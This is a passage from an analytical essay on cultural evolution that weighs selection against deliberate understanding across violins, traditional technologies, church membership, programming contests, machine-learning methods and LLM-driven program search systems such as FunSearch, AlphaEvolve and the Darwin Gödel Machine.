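| How makers choose the next model | Average gain in length per round | Rounds needed for a 30% gain |
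|---|---|---|
| The better of two, judged perfectly | 1.1% | 23 |
| The best of ten, judged perfectly | 3.1% | 9 |
| The best of ten, judged poorly | 0.9% | 29 |

Even the poor judges would need only one round every seven years to finish within two centuries. Without selection, errors would often cancel out, and the typical drift in a lineage would take about 170 rounds to reach the same distance. That drift would be as likely to lead to shorter holes as to longer ones.

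Accidental changes and a fair ear would have been enough to produce this curve, but so would makers deliberately lengthening the holes a little at a time. Derex concedes in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022) that the study cannot exclude intentional exploration close to existing designs. The scatter among one maker's instruments doesn't settle the matter, because it can include small experiments as well as mistakes. *Decoupling Design* treats the slow pace as evidence against a sudden insight, which seems fair, but a careful maker may also change a design slowly.

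Makris told New Atlas that the instrument makers "had to be listening" and choosing good instruments to replicate, but that "we can't say" whether they understood the benefit of a more slender hole. In his account, the makers resemble Darwin's pointer owners, who chose good dogs without controlling how the puppies would differ.

The violin historian Stewart Pollens rejected the theory of accidental errors in the string-instrument magazine *The Strad*. He wrote that makers in Cremona followed strict rules of proportion from the early 16th century and that Stradivari shaped his f-holes with drafting instruments and templates. The calculation, however, assumes that errors accumulate from one copy to the next. If a maker cuts a hundred violins from one template, their holes will scatter around the same length, and a lasting change requires a new template. With a new template every 20 years, a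 30% gain would need an average increase of about 2.7% each time. Accidental errors could still produce this if makers based each template on the longest of about seven holes, but deliberate redesign becomes a more natural explanation.

Pollens also thought that the open, elongated holes in the late work of Giuseppe Guarneri, "del Gesù", were plainly intentional. He said that these eccentric instruments skewed the graph of hole length, and that the trend would revert to the mean if the graph included later makers and other families. In his account, loudness was not the main aim of early violin makers. When louder violins were later needed for large concert halls, people reworked the plates, necks, bridges and strings of old violins but left the f-holes alone.

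His case for intention rests on his judgement of the instruments, not on any record of del Gesù's thinking. The later trend is stronger evidence against selection for power, which should have kept the holes long if it had continued. But it doesn't rule out selection for power in Cremona before del Gesù's death, and later makers had other ways to make a violin louder.

The outline of the violin's body could serve as a rough neutral comparison for the length of its sound holes. *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* reports that outlines changed over time and followed makers' known imitation of one another, although many of the differences do not affect the sound. Steady change in an old instrument is therefore not enough to show that anyone was selecting for acoustics. If hole length changed no faster or more consistently than details that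 do not affect the sound, the case for selection by ear would weaken.

### When conditions change

A custom refined by selection may still fail when conditions change. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, Cathal O'Madagain and Michael Tomasello imagine an apprentice who watches adults wrap sinew around an arrow's shaft, just below the stone tip. The sinew's main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting, though it seems to be there to hold the tip on. If the apprentice later has no sinew, she may use a copper ring, which secures the tip but lets the shaft split on first impact. If the adults had told her what the sinew was for, she would have chosen something that reinforces the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.

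The apprentice goes wrong because she has a false theory, and one broken arrow would reveal the problem. Knowing why something works matters more when failure does more damage. The same paper gives the example of tying up a canoe, where the only convincing test of a knot is a storm that may carry the canoe away. A good explanation lets people choose a knot without waiting for the storm. But the explanation has to be right, and some readers in the wheel experiments kept a misleading theory after watching their own wheels roll.

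Cassava poses this problem because, as *Konzo* reports, water shortage raises the level of cyanide-producing compounds in the plant. A cook who knew why she grated the roots and waited could grate more finely or wait longer in a drought. A cook who relied on bitterness might also adapt, if the roots tasted worse and she kept working until the taste improved. A cook who always waited three days would have no reason to change.

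Yet people may skip a step even when they know it is necessary. A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay quoted the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots from the fields. Rosling wrote that everyone had always known the roots needed three days of processing, but nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. People may have been more willing to break the rule because it had worked so well. Mercier replied that people could plausibly learn why raw cassava is unsafe, since its effects seemed acute, whereas Henrich's argument mostly concerns the later stages of processing.

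### Refining a tool or adding a principle

Derex thinks much of the disagreement about the role of understanding comes from treating two processes as one. People can refine a tool that uses a fixed set of natural effects, which he calls Type I cumulative cultural evolution, or they can bring in a new effect (Type II). For example, a hunter can sharpen a wooden spear only until the point becomes too fragile. Hardening the wood with fire changes the material, so the hunter can then sharpen the point further.

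Bicycles went through the same alternation. Riders of the first two-wheelers pushed along the ground with their feet. Pedals on the front wheel added leverage, and makers then refined the design by enlarging that wheel until the bicycle became dangerously unstable. With a chain drive, a bicycle no longer needed a large wheel to go fast.

In Derex's view, refinement needs little foresight, because somebody can make a mistake, notice that the result is better and keep it. He gives the violin's sound holes and the wheel experiments as examples. Adding a principle usually takes more foresight. Bending a stick shows that wood is springy, but this does not help a hunter until he has combined the stick with a string and a projectile. Derex argues that somebody with no relevant knowledge has effectively no chance of building a bow by accident, because they would have no reason to carry out all the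 steps.

If he is right, the evidence that people can improve things without understanding them covers only part of technology. The two Hadza questions, about draw weight and brace height, concern adjustments to an existing bow, so the answers, good or bad, reveal little about how anyone first came to store energy in bent wood.

But adding a principle does not always require reasoning either. Derex notes that animals cracking nuts with stones can produce sharp flakes by accident, and that people who used fire to clear land would have seen what it did to food, wood and stone. Cassava processing may have a similar history. A cook who grated the roots to get a smoother dough would have started the enzyme reaction without intending to. It is also not always clear what counts as a new principle. The change from round holes to f-holes made far better use of the edge of the opening, and an analyst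 could call it either a refinement or a new principle. Derex's claims about the thinking each process requires are also mainly theoretical, and he acknowledges that most experiments have tested only refinement.

### Lost reasons and lost failures

Archaeologists sometimes infer understanding from the complexity of what they find. The Past's *Technological evolution* covers a January 2026 paper on early hunters in southern Africa who used arrow poison. Marlize Lombard, one of its authors, said the find was evidence that the hunters "understood how to use nature's chemistry" to hunt more efficiently. Anders Högberg, who led the Gothenburg wheel experiment, said that using arrow poison requires planning, patience and an understanding of cause and effect. A hunter who follows a poisoned animal until it collapses can learn that the poison kills. But Tukanoan cooks carry out a complicated chemical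 process without knowing the chemistry, so the sophistication of a method is a poor guide to how much its users understood. It is an even poorer guide to what its inventors understood, because their reasons may have been lost, or later users may have invented new ones.

Most failures are also missing from the objects that survive, which distorts any estimate of what selection contributed. In the earlier example of four workshops, nobody copied the worst tool. If that tool rotted, an archaeologist might find only the other three.

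| | All four original tools | Only the three that people copied |
|---|---|---|
| Original average | 2.5 | 3 |
| Successors' average | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gain from selection | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gain from thought | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Selection's share | 75% | 50% |

Leaving one failed tool out of the record cuts the measured effect of selection by two-thirds. Leaving out a tool that was excellent but unpopular can make the effect look larger than it was. Museums make the problem worse when they keep the finest violins and nobody keeps the ones that players threw away.

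Hadza men still make bows, so researchers could avoid part of this problem by watching them work. They could record every bow that a maker abandons or that nobody copies, and ask him the purpose of each change while he still remembers it.

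## Records of religions, programming contests and machine-learning methods

Surveys, contest websites and software repositories hold fuller records than museums do. They show what people started with, what they changed and, in the best cases, every failed attempt. These people had aims of their own, such as raising a family or winning a contest, so we can ask how much selection added to their own efforts.

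### Protestant churches in the United States

In the 1950s, over 60% of American Protestants belonged to "mainline" denominations, mainly the Methodist, Lutheran, Presbyterian and Episcopalian churches. By the 1990s only about 40% did, and the rest belonged to conservative denominations such as the Southern Baptist Convention and the Assemblies of God. Most explanations assumed that people were converting. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) traces this debate to a writer named Kelley, who argued that churches with strict demands attracted new members most successfully.

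Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, pointed out that conversion was only one of five possible causes. The other four possibilities were that conservative women had more children, that fewer people were leaving conservative churches for mainline ones, that mainline members were giving up Protestantism faster, and that more outsiders were joining conservative churches.

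To separate these causes, they built a model that projects each group from one generation to the next. It multiplies the number of births per woman by 0.49, the proportion of babies who are girls, and by the chance that a woman survives to the typical childbearing age. If that chance is 95%, a group that averages three births per woman has 1.40 daughters to replace each mother, while a group that averages two has 0.93. The first group grows by 40% in a generation and the second shrinks by 7%, even if nobody converts. A growing group also grows faster if its women have children younger.

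Most of the data came from the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about their current denomination and the one they grew up in. Hout and his colleagues ran the model with only the differences in fertility, so that everyone stayed in their childhood denomination. They then made fertility equal and added different kinds of switching.

Fertility alone accounted for 76% of the trend among people born between 1903 and 1973. Among women born early in the century, those from conservative denominations had nearly one more child on average than those from mainline denominations. Conversion from mainline to conservative churches accounted for none of the trend, because its rate had not risen. Most of the rest came from a fall in switching from conservative to mainline churches, and a smaller part from people raised in mainline churches who left organised religion.

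A fall in departures can look like success in recruiting. Suppose, for example, that 40% of Protestants are conservative and conservative families have three children for every two in a mainline family.

| | Conservative share in the next generation |
|---|---|
| Families of equal size, nobody switches | 40% |
| Larger conservative families, nobody switches | 50% |
| Larger conservative families, one conservative child in ten becomes mainline | 45% |

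If conservative children stop leaving, the conservative share rises by five more points, even with no converts. The example also shows why 76% is not the only possible answer. Larger families add ten points when nobody switches but nine when a tenth of the conservative children leave, because some of the extra children leave too. The result therefore depends on the order in which the causes are added, though only slightly in this example.

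A constant rate of conversion can still change a group's share if more people leave than join, so the projections are needed to tell whether conversion had an effect. The figures for the youngest adults are uncertain because many people in their late twenties who grew up in mainline churches reported no religion, and some may have returned later. Including people aged 25 to 34 substantially changed the end of the series.

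### Selection that nobody planned

Children usually learn their religion from their parents, so a family with three children tends to pass on its affiliation to more people than a family with two. This is a difference in fitness, and its effect counts as selection in the Price equation whatever the parents intended. Mainline women and clergy had been prominent in campaigns for birth control, which conservative Protestants opposed, and Hout and colleagues suggest that mainline couples may have begun limiting their families sooner. Those couples may have planned their families carefully without wanting their churches to have a smaller share of Protestants, just as the pointer owner Darwin described did not want a new breed.

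The result does not show that conservative doctrine caused the larger families. Conservative Protestants were more concentrated in the South and in rural areas elsewhere, and had lower incomes and status on average. If rural families were larger whatever their church, conservative Protestantism spread partly because of where its members lived. A church might also encourage large families in order to grow, in which case some of the selection would have been planned.

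We can't attribute the remaining 24% to deliberate optimisation either. A convert who copies a friend's religion is also evidence of selection if we count the friend as the cultural parent, but the same conversion appears in the transmission term if we count the convert's mother and father instead.

Fertility may matter less in future. By the time of the study, the difference had narrowed, and conservative women in the most recent cohorts to finish having children had only slightly more than mainline women. Births also cannot explain faster changes. *Explaining the Rise of Americans with No Religious Preference* reports that the share of American adults who preferred no religion stayed at 7% for about 20 years, then doubled to 14% during the 1990s. If new adults replaced a fifth of the adult population in that decade and nobody else changed preference, about 42% of the new adults would have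 had to prefer no religion. The 7% of adults without a religion could not have raised that many, so many people raised in a religion must have left it, or at least stopped reporting one.

Douglas argued that selection explains much more of how religions spread than their founders' plans do. The study of Protestants supports him only on how two groups of existing churches gained and lost ground in one country. It does not show how their doctrines arose, or how many rival doctrines failed before surveys began.

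### Programming contests with open entries

Contest records do include the failures. Between 1998 and 2012, MathWorks, the maker of the programming language MATLAB, ran week-long contests in which anyone could enter a program to solve a hard puzzle. The puzzles had too many possible solutions for a program to find the best one in the time available, so contestants looked for good approximations. A computer scored each program, mainly on the quality of its solutions and its speed. The website then published the code, score and contestant's username, and everybody else could copy the program and change it.

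In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries from 19 contests. The best program in a contest was on average 40 times better than the first one. To measure copying, they divided the number of lines two programs shared by the programs' average length, so two 100-line programs with 90 lines in common have a similarity of 0.9. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leading entry at the time. Only 3.8% consisted mostly of new lines.

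The researchers called small changes to the leading program "tweaks" and large departures from it "leaps". Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, depending on the cutoff between them, and by 16 to one among entries that took the lead. About 6% of all entries took the lead. The success rates and shares of the total gain in the table follow from these figures.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
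|---|---|---|
| Share of all entries | 67–75% | 25–33% |
| Share of entries that took the lead | 94% | 6% |
| Chance of taking the lead | About 8% | A little over 1% |
| Average gain on taking the lead (0–1 scale) | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Share of the total gain | About 60% | About 40% |

Leaps rarely succeeded, and many failed badly, but the successful ones gained about 11 times as much. Even counting failures, the average leap added 1.4 to 2 times as much to the leading score as the average tweak. These averages depend heavily on a few very large gains. They also understate the value of leaps, because a successful leap gave other contestants a new program to tweak.

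Code similarity is an imperfect measure of how much thought went into a change, because a deep insight can alter just three lines and renaming every variable can alter hundreds without improving anything.

### How much the contests owed to selection

Contestants may have had more foresight than the low success rate suggests, because each entry had to beat a program that dozens of people might already have improved. Contestants could also learn a program's score only by submitting it, so they may have submitted some entries as tests that they expected to fail. A random change to a line of code would usually stop the program from working at all. But without a set of random changes for comparison, we cannot tell from the 6% success rate how much better than chance the programmers were.

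Selection clearly determined what people worked on. They copied the leading program much more than others. On average, successful entries contained lines first written by 19 contestants. A typical contestant took code directly from only about three earlier entries, but those already contained code from many others, so contestants could combine a large number of ideas without looking for them. This resembles the recombination in Miu and Morgan's simulation, except that the contestants also reasoned about what they copied.

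A drawback of copying the leader was that programs became more alike as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that contestants may have neglected promising ideas that did not immediately take the lead, and that a population does not necessarily arrive at the best program.

The later contests came close to including the missing comparison without selection. On the first day, contestants could see neither scores nor other people's programs, and on the second they saw only how their own entries ranked. The researchers left those days out of the analysis. Even with those days included, a fair comparison would need contestants who kept working in isolation for the whole week.

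### What the best contestants did

In a second study, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), Miu, Gulley and colleagues compared the 1,964 contestants. Contestants rarely took the lead if they nearly always submitted programs unlike the leading one, or if they submitted only close copies of it. The most successful contestants usually worked from the leading program but sometimes tried something very different.

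In the researchers' statistical model, contestants whose programs were on average 0.1 closer to the leader had 42% higher odds of ever taking the lead. Contestants whose similarity to the leader varied over a range 0.1 wider had 48% higher odds. The second result may partly reflect persistence, because the model did not include how many programs each contestant submitted. Someone who submits a single program has no range and only one chance to lead. Contestants who took the lead had submitted ten times as many programs on average as those who never did.

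Contestants also seem to have paid attention to reputation. Later programs were more similar to the entries of people who had taken the lead, even when those entries had not led and after allowing for their scores. Part of this effect could arise because a losing entry may resemble its author's own winning program. But the pattern also held for people who had led only in a different contest. If reputation explains it, contestants chose what to copy partly for reasons other than the quality of the code, even though everyone could see exact scores.

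*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a computer tournament in which tinkering was less useful. Competing strategies could invent a behaviour, copy one, refine one they had or use one to earn points. The successful strategies spent little time learning and learned mostly by copying, and refinement was generally not worthwhile. The incentives probably explain the difference. A strategy in the tournament could earn points from an exact copy of a behaviour, whereas an exact copy of the leading MATLAB program could not take the lead.

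### Gated layers

Machine-learning researchers also publish their methods with scores, and other researchers copy the methods that score well. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google tested a small change to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer contains layers that multiply their input by one grid of numbers, apply a simple function, and multiply the result by a second grid. The usual function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a gated layer, the network multiplies the input by an extra grid and uses the result to scale the function's output:

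- ordinary layer: max(xW, 0)W₂
- gated layer (ReGLU): (max(xW, 0) ⊗ xV)W₂.

Here x is the input, W, V and W₂ are the grids, and ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. If xW is (3, −1) and xV is (2, 4), the ordinary layer passes on (3, 0) and the gated layer passes on (6, 0).

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared three ordinary layers with five gated ones. The gated layers had three grids instead of two, so he made each of their grids a third smaller to keep the total size the same. The scores measure how badly each network predicted missing stretches of text, so lower is better.

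| Layer | Gated | After 65,536 training steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | No | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU | Yes | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Every gated layer finished ahead of every ordinary one. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

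Shazeer based his variants on earlier work. He combined gating, which other researchers had proposed in 2016, with functions that had already worked elsewhere. The five gated layers finished 0.032 ahead of the standard layer on average, and the best finished 0.044 ahead. Choosing the best of the five therefore provided about 27% of the best layer's gain, and using gating at all provided the rest. Luck could account for about half of that 27%, since repeated short runs of the same layer typically differed by about 0.005. But this calculation covers only one paper, and gating was available to Shazeer because it had already survived earlier tests.

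*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many changes to the transformer under common conditions. The standard transformer scored 1.865, where lower is better. GEGLU scored 1.807, and two other gated layers scored about 1.83. Several other changes made the network worse. One was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had selected in a different setting. It scored 1.890, so its earlier advantage did not carry over.

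### An explanation six years later

SwiGLU and similar methods are now standard in openly available language models. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that the reasons for these methods' advantage remain unclear, and propose that gating speeds up training.

When a network learns from one example, its answers to other examples change too. Lyu and colleagues describe these effects with a table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel. If the table's condition number κ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) is high, the network learns some patterns much more slowly than others. After t steps, the training error is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. Reducing that limit to 1% of the starting value takes about 460 steps if κ is 100, and about 44 if κ is 10.

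In the simplified network, gating multiplies each entry in the table by the similarity of the two examples. Unrelated examples have a similarity near zero, so they interfere with each other less. With n training examples and d numbers in each input, κ grows in proportion to n/d without gating and n/d² with it. The proof covers a two-layer network with random inputs. In experiments with larger networks, including the language model GPT-2, when gated and ordinary versions fitted the training data equally well, the gaps between their training and test errors were similar. This suggests that gating mainly helps a network learn faster.

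Shazeer's results give some support to this account. If gating only speeds up learning, its advantage should shrink as training continues, and the lead of all five gated layers did shrink between the short and long runs. GEGLU's fell from 0.055 to 0.044. But most of the lead remained after eight times as much training, and each layer had only one long run. The explanation is plausible for simple networks but unproven for the large models that use gating, and it appeared years after engineers had adopted the method.

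### Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 with an explanation that later experiments challenged. A network usually learns from examples in small batches, and their method adjusts each internal signal so that it has a standard average and spread across the batch. They argued that each layer would otherwise have to keep adapting as the layers before it changed, a problem they called internal covariate shift. Networks trained much faster with batch normalisation, and the method soon became common.

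In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras, Ilyas and Madry tested this explanation by adding constantly changing noise to the signals after normalisation, which made them less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. The researchers proposed instead that the method makes the error change more smoothly as the network's parameters change, so each training step is a more reliable guide to the next.

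Other researchers have since found that batch normalisation has further effects, such as allowing larger training steps and making very deep networks behave like shallower ones at the start of training. By 2021, Brock and colleagues could match the best accuracy in image recognition without it, by achieving some of the same effects in other ways. This is good evidence of causal understanding, because they could predict what would go wrong without the method and prevent it. Researchers still do not attribute its success to a single cause.

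The original explanation was useful even if it was wrong or incomplete, because it led to a method worth testing. Other engineers then kept the method for its results, without having to settle why it worked.

### Methods that began with a prediction

Some methods owe more to deliberate optimisation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for how error depends on a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The formula implied that Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. A model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, should do better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

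Hoffmann and colleagues used the 400 smaller models as measurements and did not pick the best one to copy. They understood what made a model better in the sense that they could predict the effect of a change, although they did not need to know why error follows such a regular curve.

Greg Yang and colleagues relied more on theory. Also in 2022, they published rules, derived from the mathematics of very wide networks, for how training settings should change as a network grows. Engineers could then find good settings for a small model and use them to train a large one. Yang and colleagues transferred settings from a model of 40 million parameters to one of 6.7 billion. They still found the settings by trial and error, but the theory let them run the trials on a model less than a hundredth of the size.

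A derivation is only as reliable as its assumptions. In 2017 the inventors of the SeLU function derived its constants to keep signals stable in deep networks of a simple kind. Transformers are built differently, and in the 2021 comparison a transformer using SeLU had an error of 1.967, higher than the standard transformer and every gated layer tested. The theory had guided the choice of function, but researchers had to test it in a transformer to find out whether it was useful there.

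### Family trees of AI models

Developers copy whole models as well as methods. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models that others can download and fine-tune (train further for a new purpose). For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million of these models. Developers who fine-tune a model can tag it with the name of the original, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants, and its tree spanned five generations.

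They compared the models' descriptions, giving more weight to rarer terms. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them. If the traits are chosen at random and the children never make the same change, each child shares eight traits with the parent, and the children share 6.4 with each other on average. If the children make the same two changes, they still share eight traits with the parent but all ten with each other.

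The tags themselves may explain part of this result. Siblings share a tag that names their parent, which the parent does not have, so any comparison that includes the tag will make them look more alike. The trends in individual traits are stronger evidence that the changes had a direction:

- **Licences:** the child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases. Changes tended to run from restrictive or commercial licences to more open ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms.
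- **Languages:** parents often listed many languages, and their descendants listed fewer, most often English.
- **Documentation:** a parent's description was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the derived models had descriptions that appeared to be automatically generated.
- **Tasks:** the listed task changed in 23% of cases, broadly from processing raw inputs to generating text or images, and then to classification and reinforcement learning.

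Laufer and colleagues noted which way developers more often switched between each pair of the 20 most common licences. They found an order of the licences that matched 132 of the 140 directions. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance that any order would match so many is less than one in a billion.

These changes were therefore directed, but they were not necessarily improvements. They also aren't evidence of selection, because they happened between parent and child and so belong to transmission. Some were probably deliberate, as when a developer turned a general language model into a classifier. Others may have come from software that fills in descriptions automatically. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure favours English and open licences, but developers' habits alone could produce the same trends.

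The records also describe what developers reported, which may differ from what the models can do. A model whose developer lists only English may still answer in French. Changes to the website can alter what people report, and many developers may not name the parent model. The largest families grew along S-shaped curves, but several processes can produce that shape, as Houkes found with other innovations.

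To measure selection, researchers would have to check whether models with a particular trait have more descendants. The family trees already contain the counts needed. If models with open licences were fine-tuned more often than otherwise similar models with restrictive ones, selection would be adding to the drift. If developers preferred the restrictively licensed models because they were more capable, selection would be working against the drift, much as prestige worked against easy songs in Nettle's simulation.

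## Search programs in which a language model proposes and a test selects

MATLAB contestants wrote programs, a computer scored them, and other contestants copied the leader. Engineers have since automated this cycle by giving the contestants' job to a language model. The systems they designed fall between cultural selection and deliberate optimisation, because the model supplies guided variation and an automatic test does the selecting. Engineers can also rerun such a system with one part switched off.

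### How FunSearch works

Researchers had combined language models with evolutionary algorithms before Google DeepMind built FunSearch, but FunSearch used this approach to produce new results on open mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them in a line, from a grid with three positions along each dimension. The problem is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, so no computer could check every possible collection.

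The user supplies an evaluator, which measures the cap set that a program builds, and a program skeleton, which adds points one at a time and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that decides which points to try first. It repeats five steps:

1. **Store:** a database holds the working programs in separate groups, called islands.
2. **Choose parents:** FunSearch picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
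3. **Rewrite:** a prompt shows the language model both programs, labelled as versions 0 and 1 with the better one second, and ends with the heading for version 2. The model writes version 2.
4. **Evaluate:** a computer runs the new program and scores it.
5. **Retain:** programs that fail to run properly disappear, and the rest join the store. From time to time FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

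After generating on the order of a million programs, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper about FunSearch's successor, says that such a loop "mimics natural selection". The comparison fits the evaluator better than the model, because a gene mutates without regard to which of its ancestors did well, whereas the model is given two ranked programs and was trained on a great deal of other code.

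According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points. At that rate, a researcher would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. Keeping the best of those runs adds another round of selection, in which no run inherits anything from the others.

### Replacing the model with random changes

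The supplement also reports ablations on the related task of building a set of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians can use to construct large cap sets. Each version of FunSearch was run five times.

| Version | Runs that built the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 |
| One parent in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island | 0 |
| No evolution (every prompt shows only the initial program) | 0 |
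| No skeleton | 0 |
| A different language model, StarCoder | 0 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 |

These counts are weak evidence on their own. If the full version and another version were equally good and had two successes between them, the full version would have both 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is more informative, and by that measure removing the skeleton or the evolution was especially harmful.

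The last row covers runs that kept selection but made the variation nearly blind. In place of the model, a program inserted, deleted and altered operations at random. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run built more than 2,763 of the 3,003 vectors. That is 92% of the target, but the skeleton may build a large set even with a poor priority function, so the figure doesn't measure how much blind variation contributed. The researchers had also tuned the random changes so that these changes could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. The results were still better than the researchers expected, and they credited the skeleton and the evolutionary process.

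People also guided the search between runs. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a program that had solved a smaller version of the task, they noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically, which partly explained why it worked. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which is how FunSearch reached the larger one.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of attempts rather than millions.

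AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be used repeatedly on larger grids. AlphaEvolve's method can, and multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 grids with it in five stages takes about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's.

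AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods themselves. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The second measure rewarded partial progress, because a program could improve its score by succeeding more reliably before it broke any record.

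The winning program required 15 mutations. Some added random noise to help the search explore. Another rewarded numbers close to whole or half values, which the evaluator could round to get an exact answer. Many of these changes have code comments that read like an engineer's explanations, so the variation was clearly guided. But a sensible comment does not prove that the change helped, because a useless change can survive in the same program as a useful one.

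Novikov and colleagues tested what each part contributed on this task, and some parts on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Performance fell when they started every prompt from the same initial program and when they removed background information about the problem. It also fell on the multiplication task when they used only a small language model. They call each contribution significant, but they show the losses as curves averaged over three runs and don't state their size.

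Starting every prompt from the initial program removes the chance to improve on earlier successes, but it doesn't remove selection, because the evaluator can still pick the best result at the end. To remove selection, the researchers would have needed a neutral condition in which AlphaEvolve chose parents without regard to their scores.

People also prepared the problem that each of these versions started with. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. They built their causal understanding into the evaluator, so an ablation of the loop cannot show its effect.

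### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. This would be a very pure form of deliberate optimisation, but such proofs are impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The search starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. A second language model reads a record of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is poor. The underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents stay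 the same throughout.

Those rules favour agents that score well and have few offspring. If an agent solves a fraction α of the tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / [(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))(1 + n)].

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only 20%. Weak variants therefore stay in use, since they may lead to better ones. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

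After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved by the best agent had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The improvements included editing specific lines instead of replacing whole files, and choosing the best of several attempts at a task. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced ones.

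| Version | Which agent becomes the parent | Which agent writes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive, by the formula | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification | Any in the archive, by the formula | Always the original agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest one that still works | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

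Zhang and colleagues treat the last row as a test of the archive, but that condition also removes nearly all selection by score. Each new agent replaces the last if it can still edit code, however low its score. The condition is therefore close to neutral, and its agents gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Always building on the best agent raised the SWE-bench gain to 19.7 points, and sometimes building on weaker agents as well raised it to 30.

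Removing self-modification lowered the score by 11 points, and removing the archive lowered it by 27. These losses add up to 38 points, more than the total gain of 30, so, as in the workshop example, they overlap and cannot be treated as shares of the gain. The full system also cost more to run, at about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-modification or without the archive. The version without self-modification soon stopped improving, so more money might not have helped it much, but nobody can tell from these runs.

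### How far to trust the scores

When a system picks the best of many agents on a short test, it partly picks the luckiest. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues later ran the first and best agents on the full test. The first agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, which removed about a third of the apparent gain.

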